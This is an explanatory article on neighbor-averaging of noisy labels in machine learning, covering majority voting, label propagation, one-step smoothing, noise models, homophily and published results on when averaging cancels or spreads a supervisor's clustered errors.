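# When averaging labels over neighbors cancels a supervisor's errors and when it spreads them

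## How neighbor-averaging of labels works

Neighbor-averaging is a family of machine-learning methods that set or change an example's label based on the labels of similar examples. A label is the answer that accompanies a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph, "spam" for an email, or "correct" for a proposed answer to a science question. Supervised training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, and a large enough model will reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones. Neighbor-averaging can remove some of the wrong labels with little effort. It relies on similar examples usually having the same answer.

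Wrong labels are common because correct ones are slow to produce. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, reported that a phonetic transcription of speech could take 400 times as long as the recording, and that experts took several years to produce parse trees for a few thousand sentences. Developers therefore often settle for a quicker, less reliable supervisor. A supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, whether a person, a rule or another model. Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels*, mention hashtags on social-media images and the results of text searches. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, use hand-written rules that may abstain. A weak label comes from a supervisor known to make mistakes, while a trusted label is one that somebody has checked well enough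 to treat as true. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expect trusted labels to become scarcer as models improve, since no person could reliably review a billion lines of complicated code from a superhuman model.

### Embeddings and neighbor graphs

Averaging over similar examples requires a measure of similarity. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, on the way to its output. Iscen and colleagues compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Others use straight-line distance.

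Such measures are reliable mainly over short distances. In Zhu's example, two images of a handwritten 2 can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, yet be connected by a chain of other 2s, each close to the next. A neighbor graph keeps only the short distances by linking each example to its k nearest neighbors, where k is often small. Zhu found that these sparse graphs tended to work better than fully connected ones, and suspected that this was because they leave out spurious links between dissimilar examples. Some data already have links, such as citations between papers, and the same methods can use those.

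A graph of six photographs illustrates the arithmetic. A, B and C show cats, and each links to the other two. D, E and F show dogs and are linked in the same way. One more link joins C to D, a cat and a dog that look alike.

### Majority vote

The simplest form gives each example the most common label among its nearest neighbors. Suppose a supervisor labels six photographs and makes one mistake, labeling photograph A "dog" when it shows a cat. A's neighbors are B and C, both labeled "cat", so the vote corrects A. But C's neighbors are A (wrongly labeled "dog"), B ("cat") and D ("dog"), so the same vote changes C's correct label to "dog". B's neighbors are evenly split between the two labels.

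Some practitioners soften the vote. When the neighbors disagree with an example's label, some only discard the example instead of relabeling it. *XMix* (2026) separates labels that look clean from labels that look doubtful. It then replaces each doubtful label with a weighted sum of the model's predictions for the example's neighbors, giving neighbors with clean-looking labels twice the weight. *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) keeps part of the given label, in proportion to its estimated credibility, and fills the remainder from the neighbors' predictions. Both papers' methods produce soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of a single class.

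### Label propagation

Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani published label propagation in 2002 as a method for datasets in which only a few examples have labels. Zhu describes the procedure as follows.

1. Give each link a weight $w_{ij}$ that grows with similarity, and divide it by the total weight at its node: $P_{ij} = w_{ij} / \sum_k w_{ik}$.
2. Replace every soft label with the weighted average of the neighbors' soft labels: $f \leftarrow Pf$.
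3. Reset the examples that came with labels to those labels. This step is called clamping.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

A single matrix calculation gives the same result. With $L$ for the labeled examples and $U$ for the unlabeled ones,

$$f_U = (I - P_{UU})^{-1} P_{UL} Y_L ,$$

where $P_{UU}$ holds the weights among unlabeled examples, $P_{UL}$ the weights from unlabeled to labeled ones, and $Y_L$ the given labels. The formula works as long as every connected piece of the graph contains at least one label.

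Suppose that only two of the six photographs are labeled, A as "cat" and F as "dog", and that all links have equal weight. The probability of "cat" then settles at 6/7 for B, 5/7 for C, 2/7 for D and 1/7 for E, so two labels are enough to classify the other four photographs correctly. *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) explains these probabilities in terms of a random walk. Someone who starts at C and keeps following links at random has a 5/7 chance of reaching A before F.

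In 2003 Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, proposed a version without clamping. Each round mixes what arrives from the neighbors with the original label:

$$F(t+1) = \alpha S F(t) + (1-\alpha) Y .$$

Here $Y$ holds the original labels (with zeros for examples that have none), $F(t)$ the labels after $t$ rounds, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, the share that comes from neighbors. $S$ is the matrix of link weights, each divided by the square roots of the total weights at its two ends. No example links to itself, which prevents a label from reinforcing itself directly. The values converge to

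$$F^* = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha S)^{-1} Y .$$

The inverse equals a sum over paths of every length, in which a path of $t$ links carries the factor $\alpha^t$, so $\alpha$ determines how far a label reaches. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 in their experiments, so a path of fifty links still carries a factor of 0.61. Scikit-learn's *LabelSpreading*, a standard software implementation, defaults to 0.2, so a path of two links carries a factor of only 0.04.

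The same $F^*$ also minimizes a cost with two parts,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\left\| \frac{F_i}{\sqrt{D_{ii}}} - \frac{F_j}{\sqrt{D_{jj}}} \right\|^2 + \mu \sum_i \|F_i - Y_i\|^2\right),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of a link, $D_{ii}$ the total weight at a node, and $\alpha = 1/(1+\mu)$. The first part penalizes labels that differ across a link, and the second penalizes departures from what the supervisor said. Neither part refers to the truth. Bengio and colleagues point out, for a close relative of this method, that the matrix which spreads the labels depends on the graph alone and not on the labels. A wrong label thus travels exactly as far as a right one would from the same spot.

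### One-step smoothing

Graph smoothing can also stop after a single round. Lang and colleagues use this form on weak labels from a smaller language model, with embeddings from the final layer of the larger model they are training. In the notation above, where $\alpha$ is the neighbors' share, the new label is

$$l_{\text{new}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\, l(x) + \alpha \sum_j a_j\, l(x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z \cdot z_k/\tau)} .$$

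The embeddings of $x$ and $x_j$ are $z$ and $z_j$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favors the closest examples. At their setting of $\tau = 0.1$, an example whose product $z \cdot z_j$ is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. *GeoTTER* (2026) instead weights the k nearest neighbors equally, to stabilize the outputs of a classifier that was given no labeled examples of its classes.

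The table shows one round of averaging on the six photographs, with equal weights and a neighbors' share of 0.6. The figures in it are probabilities of "cat". The supervisor has mislabeled only A on the left, and both A and B on the right.

| Photograph | Label (A wrong) | Neighbors' average | New label | Label (A and B wrong) | Neighbors' average | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
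| B (cat) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C (cat) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D (dog) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| E (dog) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (dog) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one mistake, the round corrects A and leaves the other five labels correct, so all six are now right. With two adjacent mistakes, it corrects neither and also lowers C below one half, so the number of correct labels falls from four to three.

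The result also depends on the number of rounds and the share given to the neighbors. If the left-hand case continues to convergence, with the original labels keeping their share of 0.4 in every round, A ends at about 0.41. It is back on the wrong side because its own mistake and the dogs beyond C have by then lowered its neighbors' values. Lang and colleagues give the neighbors a share of only 0.1. At that setting, a label that puts all its weight on one class cannot flip in a single step, and a soft label in a two-class task can flip only if it was already between roughly 0.44 and 0.56.

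### From missing labels to wrong ones

Label propagation began as a way to fill in missing labels. Clamping, which holds the given labels fixed, makes sense for that task because the few given labels are assumed to be true, and the only risk is that the graph spreads them to points where they don't apply. Correcting wrong labels is a different task, because false labels spread along with true ones and nothing distinguishes them.

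The same formulas work for both uses. Zhou and colleagues tried the second, correcting existing labels, on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They took the output of an ordinary classifier as $Y$, and smoothing corrected the labels of the points it had misclassified. Bengio and colleagues advised letting the algorithm relabel given examples when their labels may be noisy. Pukdee and colleagues hold a few trusted labels fixed and add an adjustable penalty for moving the rest away from the supervisor's guesses. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise*, also start from a trusted set and add the most confidently corrected labels to it after each round of propagation.

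Iscen and colleagues use no trusted labels. They build the averaging into training by adding a penalty when the model's prediction for an example differs from the weighted average of its predictions for the example's neighbors. They say the noise must be "sufficiently weak or unstructured" for the correct labels to prevail.

### Kinds of label noise

Three standard models describe unstructured and structured noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines them formally. Here, $y$ is the true class, $\tilde{y}$ is the label the supervisor gives, and $K$ is the number of classes.

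Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, replaces a label with probability $\delta$. The new label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes, so each one replaces the original with probability $\delta/(K-1)$.

Class-dependent noise lets some confusions be more frequent than others. A transition matrix $T$ records them, with $T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i)$. For the classes cat, dog and truck it might be

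$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which says that a fifth of cats get the label "dog", a tenth of dogs get the label "cat", and trucks are always right. In a common special case, pair noise, nearly all the mistakes for a class go to one related class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes this as harder than uniform noise, because the wrong labels look plausible.

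Instance-dependent noise drops the assumption that all cats are equally likely to be mislabeled. The probability becomes $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, so each example $x$ has its own row of probabilities. Islam and colleagues produce such noise by degrading images. As the contrast of one dog photograph falls, the fur and snout disappear and the silhouette starts to look like a black cat. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort books into categories, and it put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". The same model could easily mislabel many similar books in this way.

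Neighbor-averaging depends more on where errors fall in the embedding space than on which noise model describes them. Scattered errors fall independently of an example's position in that space, given its true class. Uniform and class-dependent noise produce scattered errors by construction. For example, a supervisor that mislabels two in five cats at random is equally likely to mislabel a cat anywhere in the cat region. Clustered errors concentrate in particular neighborhoods, so an example with a wrong label tends to have neighbors with wrong labels. Instance-dependent noise can produce either kind. Mistakes will cluster if they follow a feature that the embedding represents, such as a book's subject, but if they follow something the embedding leaves out, they will look scattered in that space even when their cause is systematic.

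### Shared truths and shared mistakes

Neighbors need not have the same true label. Homophily is the tendency of linked examples to share one, and heterophily is the opposite case, in which most links join different classes. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives citation networks as an example of homophily, since papers mostly cite others in their own field, and supply chains as an example of heterophily, since suppliers link to manufacturers and not to one another. The usual measure, edge homophily, is the fraction of links whose two ends share a true label. For the six photographs it is 6/7. Node homophily is the same fraction calculated for each example's own links, then averaged over all examples.

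Both numbers are easy to misread. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that if 98 of 100 examples belong to one class, links drawn at random give an edge homophily of about 0.96. Homophily also depends on the choice of links. *It Takes a Graph to Know a Graph* (2025) reports that *Texas*, a small dataset of web pages, has a homophily of 0.06 with the links that come with the data and 0.55 with a graph built from the pages' features.

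*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) explains that high homophily makes propagation from true labels reliable because a node probably has the same label as its neighbor. High homophily does not ensure reliability when the labels come from a fallible supervisor. Both halves of the table above use the same graph, with a homophily of 6/7, but averaging helped in one and did damage in the other, depending on whether A's label was the only wrong one. On a strongly heterophilous graph, averaging can overwrite correct labels even if the supervisor never errs.

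Researchers hold three broad views on how averaging labels over neighbors affects a supervisor's errors. The first is that averaging cancels them, because neighbors mostly share a true label and the supervisor's mistakes are more or less independent, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. The second is that averaging spreads them, because a supervisor that misjudges one example tends to misjudge similar ones, so the average reinforces the mistake and carries it to correctly labeled examples nearby. The third is that either can happen, depending on how strongly the wrongly labeled examples connect to correctly labeled ones.

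## The case that averaging cancels errors

The case for averaging is that the labels in a neighborhood act as repeated measurements. Labeling fifteen nearly identical examples is like answering the same question fifteen times. If the supervisor is usually right and its errors are independent, the majority label will almost always be right, even though any one label may be wrong.

### The vote calculation

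Suppose a supervisor mislabels each example with probability $p$, independently of every other example, and all $k$ neighbors of an example share its true class. With two classes and an odd $k$, the vote goes wrong when more than half of the neighbors have wrong labels. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i} ,$$

where $\binom{k}{i}$ counts the ways to choose which $i$ neighbors have the wrong labels. For $p = 0.2$ and $k = 15$ it comes to 0.0042, or about 0.4%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the supervisor would get about 2,000 labels wrong, and the vote would leave about 42 wrong.

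The table gives the chance of a wrong majority for other error rates and neighborhood sizes.

| Neighbors | 10% of labels wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% |
| 51 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 7.4% |

Extra neighbors help at every error rate below one half. The correct label's expected lead, $k(1-2p)$ votes, grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation in the count grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. A higher error rate shrinks the lead, so the vote needs more neighbors to be equally reliable. It needs roughly 170 neighbors at $p = 0.4$ to be as reliable as it is with 15 at $p = 0.2$. Above one half, the wrong label is expected to lead, so extra neighbors make the vote more likely to be wrong.

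With more than two classes, the vote can be correct under far more noise if the errors are spread across the wrong classes. If a supervisor replaces 60% of labels in a ten-class dataset with a random other class, the true class still gets 40% of the votes, and each of the nine wrong classes gets under 7%. Pair noise removes this advantage because all the wrong votes go to one class. At 60% pair noise that class wins, and at 40% the last column of the table applies.

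### A bound for nearest-neighbor classification

The calculation above assumes that all the neighbors share a class. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, assume only that the probability of a class changes gradually from one place to the next. They consider two classes and symmetric noise at a rate $\tau$ below one half. For $k \geq 8$, they prove that the expected error of a nearest-neighbor vote, measured against the true labels, is at most

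$$R^* + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left(2R^* + \frac{2\tau}{1-2\tau}\right) + 5\sqrt{d}\,(k/n)^{1/(d+1)}\,\max(L,\sqrt{L}) .$$

- $R^*$ is the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier. It is above zero only if some examples are truly ambiguous.
- $2R^*/\sqrt{k}$ is the cost of judging ambiguous examples from a limited number of votes. It would be there even if the supervisor made no mistakes.
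- $2\tau/((1-2\tau)\sqrt{k})$ is the cost of the supervisor's mistakes. It is zero without noise and grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches one half.
- The remaining term is the cost of using neighbors that are some distance away. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $L$ limits how fast the class probability can change with distance.

A larger $k$ reduces the error terms that are divided by $\sqrt{k}$ but increases the error from using more distant neighbors. The best $k$ balances the two. As noise rises from 20% to 40%, the factor $2\tau/(1-2\tau)$ rises from 0.67 to 4, so it becomes worth including more distant neighbors to get more votes. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) calculate that in high dimensions the best $k$ grows as $(R^*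 + \tau/(1-2\tau))^2$. If no examples are ambiguous ($R^* = 0$), the best $k$ is 36 times as large at 40% noise as at 20%.

If $k$ grows with the dataset but becomes a shrinking share of it, every term except $R^*$ vanishes, so with enough data, voting on noisy labels does as well as voting on correct ones. This does not hold for a single neighbor. Gao and colleagues prove that with $k = 1$ and no ambiguous examples, the error settles at exactly $\tau$, so none of the supervisor's noise is cancelled.

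When noise affects one class more than the other, some errors remain however many neighbors vote. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 40% of positives and 10% of negatives. An example with a 70% chance of being positive then gets a positive label only 45% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1$), so the majority label tends to be negative, and adding neighbors makes that more certain. Clear positives still tend to get a positive vote, since 60% of their labels are right. Gao and colleagues correct the ambiguous cases by estimating the two noise rates from the data and moving the threshold, in this example from 50% to 35%. In their simulation with 8,000 training points, as $k$ grew, the error approached the Bayes error under symmetric noise but not under asymmetric noise, as the theory predicts. On images of handwritten digits, divided into two groups of classes, a plain vote still reached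 91.5% test accuracy after they flipped 40% of the training labels.

The bound describes how the error scales but is far too loose to predict its size. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, with 50,000 examples and 50 neighbors, the term for the neighbors' distance is about 159 times the larger of $L$ and $\sqrt{L}$. Gao and colleagues place the data in a cube with sides of length 1, whose diagonal is 32 in this case, so $L$ must be at least 1/32 for the class probability to get from 0 to 1 anywhere inside it. The bound is therefore above 28, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. If voting works in such spaces, it must be because embeddings are much better organized than the theorem assumes.

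### Why embeddings help

The embeddings of a well-trained classifier form a tight group for each class, with few examples between groups. Stromberg and colleagues connect this with neural collapse, in which networks late in training tend to draw all examples of a class together. An example's fifty nearest neighbors then mostly come from its own group, however many dimensions the embedding has, which is close to the situation in the vote calculation.

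The grouping can be made without the supervisor's labels. Developers often take embeddings from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and leave its weights unchanged. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, point out that wrong labels cannot distort these embeddings, because the model computes them without using the labels. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), which identifies individual radio transmitters from their signals, relies on the same property. It first learns an embedding without labels, so that signals from one transmitter cluster together regardless of their labels. It then scores each signal's label by the share of neighboring signals that have the same label.

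How well this works depends heavily on the embedding. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) tested a neighbor vote with correct labels on eight image embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy ranged from 72.0% with a model trained to fill in missing parts of images to 99.4% with DINOv2, which also learned from images without labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 91.7%. At the low end, the vote was wrong on more than half the images even though the labels were correct, so it has little chance of fixing wrong labels.

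### One round of voting on images

Stromberg and colleagues tested the idea on embeddings of three image datasets. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, then repeatedly replaced each label with the majority label among its $k$ nearest neighbors. One round corrected most of the wrong labels. On two of the datasets, celebrity faces and birds pasted onto backgrounds, the labels remained accurate even with many neighbors. When they raised the noise level, the best $k$ also rose, as the bound suggests.

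Results on the third dataset, colored MNIST, got worse with more neighbors or more rounds. Its handwritten digits are divided into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In the lower class 90% of the digits are green and 10% red, and in the higher class the proportions are reversed. Each class therefore splits into several clusters, some of them small. Stromberg and colleagues think that the nearest neighbors of some small clusters belong to the opposite class. Once $k$ exceeds the size of such a cluster, the vote includes digits from the opposite class, and further rounds spread their labels into the cluster. The researchers used a smaller $k$ for this dataset and stopped after one round on every dataset.

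The cleaned labels also improved training. RAD is a method for raising a classifier's accuracy on its worst subgroup, such as sea birds photographed on land. It gives extra weight to the examples a simple classifier gets wrong, but when labels are noisy, many of those examples are just mislabeled. On the bird images, 20% label noise lowered RAD's worst-group accuracy from 91.2% to 50.7%, and one round of voting before training brought it back to 89.9%.

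These conditions were favorable to averaging. Stromberg and colleagues assume that the network producing the embeddings was trained on correct labels, so good labels for the task already existed and the classes were well separated before any noise was added.

### Errors in arbitrary places

People have used neighbors to catch wrong labels since at least 1972, when Wilson proposed discarding training examples that disagreed with their three nearest neighbors. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta applied this to neural networks in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020). They trained a preliminary network on the available labels, used its final-layer scores as the embedding, discarded every example whose label disagreed with the neighbors' vote, and trained again on the rest.

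Their theorem covers two classes and allows the wrong labels to fall anywhere. Randomness no longer guarantees that they are spread out, so the theorem measures their spacing instead. Let $C$ be the set of corrupted points and $S_2(C)$ the smallest distance between any two of them. The guarantee holds when

$$K_l \, \frac{\log^2(1/\delta)\,\log n}{\Delta^2} \;\leq\; k \;\leq\; K_u \min\{S_2(C)^D, \Delta^{D/\alpha}\}\; n .$$

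In this formula, $n$ is the number of uncorrupted examples, $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the class probability varies, and $K_l$ and $K_u$ are constants that depend on the data. The theorem covers examples whose class probability differs from one half by at least the margin $\Delta$. For all of these examples, the vote agrees with a label exactly when that label is the best available answer.

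A neighborhood that holds $k$ of $n$ examples has a volume of roughly $k/n$. The upper limit on $k$ keeps this volume from growing much beyond the space around each corrupted point, so few corrupted points fit into any one neighborhood and the correct labels outweigh them in the average.

This condition is strict. Two corrupted points that nearly coincide make $S_2(C)$ tiny, however well spread the others are. A bounded space can hold only a limited number of points at a given distance from one another, so the condition also limits the corrupted share of the data to the order of $1/k$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who mislabels a fifth of a very large dataset at random. For that case the argument has to rest on independence, as in the vote calculation.

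Bahri and colleagues illustrate the effect of spacing with 100 correctly labeled points in two classes and 100 mislabeled points on a square grid. As they shrank the grid, a vote among ten neighbors became less accurate on new points and needed more correct examples to compensate.

Bahri and colleagues also ran the full method on real datasets at eleven noise rates from 0 to 1, and summarized each method by the area under its error curve, where lower is better. With uniform noise and 5% of the labels trusted, discarding the outvoted examples reduced the area from 4.95 to 1.62 on photographs of house numbers and from 6.74 to 5.03 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the area rose slightly, from 9.29 to 9.57. On the house numbers and CIFAR-10, the method did worse relative to its competitors when the mistakes followed a fixed mapping between classes. They attribute this to the structure of the noise,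 which makes it harder to filter out by majority vote.

### Averaging during training

Neighbor-consistency training, the method of Iscen and colleagues, weighs its penalty for disagreeing with neighbors against the usual loss on the supervisor's labels. The total loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{neighbors}} ,$$

and the neighbors come from whichever batch of examples the model is processing. In their tuning runs on CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.9$ worked best at every nonzero noise level, so agreement with neighbors counted nine times as much as agreement with the supervisor.

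The clearest test of neighbor consistency used mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with 20% uniform label noise. Ordinary training reached 63.4% accuracy, and training with neighbor consistency reached 67.8%. A model trained only on the correctly labeled images reached 70.4%, so the method recovered a little over 60% of the accuracy lost to the noise.

Neighbor consistency had less accuracy to recover when the noise was more realistic. In another version of the dataset, 40% of the images were false hits from an image search engine. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary training, 64.6% with neighbor consistency, and 64.8% with the false hits removed. Iscen and colleagues explain that the false hits often resemble the class they are labeled with, so they remain useful for training. The resemblance also led the model to learn some of the wrong labels even with neighbor consistency.

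On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric label noise, ordinary training reached 25.9% accuracy. Combining neighbor consistency with ELR, which keeps a model close to its own early predictions, raised this to 91.6%. But ELR alone reached 90.9%, so the averaging added only 0.7 points. On a large clothing dataset with naturally occurring noise, neighbor consistency alone raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.4%.

### Why average before training

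A model that cannot memorize its training data has to compromise between conflicting labels, so it does some averaging of its own. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, show that averaging labels explicitly can still help. Training minimizes a smooth stand-in for the error rate, because the error rate is too hard to minimize directly. If the model is even slightly the wrong kind for the data, minimizing the stand-in on raw labels can lead to the wrong classifier no matter how much data there is. Combining several labels first can still lead to the best classifier.

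Their simplest example is ranking three or more items from pairwise comparisons. With one comparison per training example, no convex loss (the kind that is easiest to minimize) reliably leads to the right ranking. Ordinary squared error does so when each training example combines at least as many comparisons as there are items. One way of combining labels they consider is nearest-neighbor voting. Their results assume the combined labels are independent draws, so they strengthen the case for averaging scattered errors but don't address other errors.

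### Recent work with foundation models

Better embeddings have made the basic vote much stronger than it was in 2020. Di Salvo and colleagues classify images from DINOv2 embeddings without training a network. They give each training label a reliability score, which depends on how many neighbors, between 11 and 51, must be counted before their vote matches that label. A new image gets its label from a vote among its neighbors, in which more reliable labels count for more.

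With 50 images in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 60% symmetric noise, about 300 of the 500 labels were wrong. The weighted vote still classified 93.1% of the test images correctly. A linear classifier on the same embeddings reached 68.4% with the standard loss and 85.3% with the best of the noise-resistant losses. In further tests on unbalanced datasets, using 11 neighbors generally worked better under light noise and using 51 worked better under heavy noise.

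Voting did less well on labels from human annotators. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabeled about 40% of the images, the weighted vote reached 97.2% and an unweighted vote 95.3%, compared with 99.4% for both on correct labels. The best linear classifier with a noise-resistant loss reached 98.3%, so voting was no longer the strongest method.

Newer methods use the neighbors' vote as one step among several. Nguyen et al. (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, accept a label if it matches the neighbors' majority, train a classifier on the accepted labels, and use the classifier to recheck the others. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) deals with labels written by a language model. For each example with a suspicious label, it collects weighted candidate labels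 from the neighbors and keeps a single candidate if its weight is high enough, or the top two otherwise.

Bahri and colleagues found similar results over a wide range of $k$, but *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that the best $k$ for its similarity-based method depends on the dataset and the model, and that one has to find it by experiment.

Strong embeddings do not make noise harmless either. Li and Wang trained classifiers on DINOv2 embeddings of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered the average accuracy across categories from 68.4% to 45.4%. They then kept only the labels that matched a simple classifier's predictions, a method related to the neighbor vote. This raised the share of correct labels from 60% to 82%, but accuracy recovered only to 51.9%. The wrong labels had not changed the embeddings, but a stable embedding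 does not help much when the classes overlap in it, and these categories were hard to tell apart even with correct labels.

### The two assumptions

The argument that averaging cancels errors assumes that neighbors share a true class. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of examples. If all 15 of an example's neighbors share its class, the chance of a wrong majority is 0.4%. If 3 of them belong to the other class, the chance rises to 4.5%, because those 3 count toward the wrong label whenever the supervisor labels them correctly. The assumption is weak for Colored MNIST and the skin lesions.

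Averaging also requires the supervisor's mistakes to be independent from one neighbor to the next. Researchers who flip labels at random build this assumption into the experiment, so the largest gains above come from tests that could not have shown it to be false. If the supervisor makes the same judgment about all fifteen neighbors, and that judgment is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, however many neighbors are used.

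## The case that averaging spreads errors

The argument that averaging spreads errors is about clustered errors. Researchers who make it agree that a vote removes scattered mistakes, but they doubt that a supervisor's mistakes are independent from one neighbor to the next.

### The poodle annotator

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who sorts photographs into cats and dogs and labels every poodle "cat". A poodle's nearest neighbors are mostly other poodles, which are also labeled "cat", so a vote among them leaves the wrong label in place.

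To show the effect, they changed 20% of the training labels in the MNIST set of handwritten digits in two ways. When they scattered the changes at random, a neural network trained on the labels still classified nearly 100% of test digits correctly. When they gave whole groups of similar digits the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80%.

They made the concentrated errors by running k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups, on each class separately in the embedding space of a network trained on correct labels. They then mislabeled every example in one group per class. Splitting each class into ten groups made about 10% of labels wrong, and splitting it into two made about 50% wrong. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network had essentially no resistance to these errors, but with uniform noise, accuracy dropped noticeably only as the noise level approached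 90%.

The experiment shows the effect of concentrated errors. It doesn't measure how common they are, because Drory and colleagues chose to put the errors in compact groups, just as other researchers chose to place them at random.

For scattered errors, they also derive the probability that the most common label among $k$ neighbors is the correct one, $c$:

$$Q = \sum_{n_1+\dots+n_K=k} \left[\,n_c > n_j \text{ for all } j \neq c\,\right] \frac{k!}{n_1!\cdots n_K!}\; q_1^{n_1}\cdots q_K^{n_K} .$$

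$K$ is the number of classes, $n_j$ is the number of neighbors with label $j$, and $q_j$ is the probability that any one neighbor has that label. The square bracket is 1 when the correct label leads and 0 otherwise. When there are two classes and all the neighbors share a true class, $Q$ is one minus the error probability from the earlier vote calculation.

The formula also explains the poodle example when applied to poodles and other dogs separately. The probability of the label "cat" is 1 among poodles and 0 among other dogs, so $Q$ is 0 for poodles and 1 for the rest. Accuracy over the whole dataset is therefore one minus the share of mislabeled examples, which matches the 80% on MNIST.

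### Why networks behave like voters

Drory and colleagues argue that the network in these experiments averages labels even though it was not instructed to, because its output for a new example tends to match the mix of labels on nearby training examples. If uniform noise redraws 30% of the labels in a ten-class dataset, about 73% of the labels in a typical neighborhood are correct and each wrong class has about 3%. The networks' output probabilities were close to these proportions. For test digits in a mislabeled region, the networks gave the highest probability to the wrong label.

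They also directly compared the outputs of a network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with the labels of each image's neighbors, and found a close match. The comparison is somewhat generous, because they chose the number of neighbors separately for each image, between 10 and 300, to get the best fit. They describe nearest-neighbor voting as a first-order approximation to what a network does. The approximation also depends on stopping the training early, before the network memorizes individual wrong labels.

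The poodle example is limited evidence against averaging. A model trained on the annotator's raw labels would also label poodles as cats, so averaging doesn't cause the error, even though it fails to fix it. Averaging makes things worse only if some of the labels in a neighborhood are correct to begin with.

### What correlated labels are worth

Most supervisors are probably less consistent than the poodle annotator. Their errors on neighboring examples are correlated, but not identical. Suppose each of $k$ neighbors has a wrong label with probability $p$, and the errors of any two neighbors have correlation $r$. The fraction of wrong labels among them, $\bar{e}$, then has variance

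$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\,r\bigr] .$$

The sum of the $k$ errors contains $k$ variances of $p(1-p)$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r\,p(1-p)$, and dividing by $k^2$ gives the formula. Independent errors would have a variance of $p(1-p)/k$. The neighbors are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r} .$$

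With 15 neighbors and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to $15/5.2$, or about 2.9. With 51 neighbors it is still only 3.2, and it cannot exceed $1/r$, or about 3.3, however many neighbors are used. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to committees of problem-solvers and gives an example in which a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

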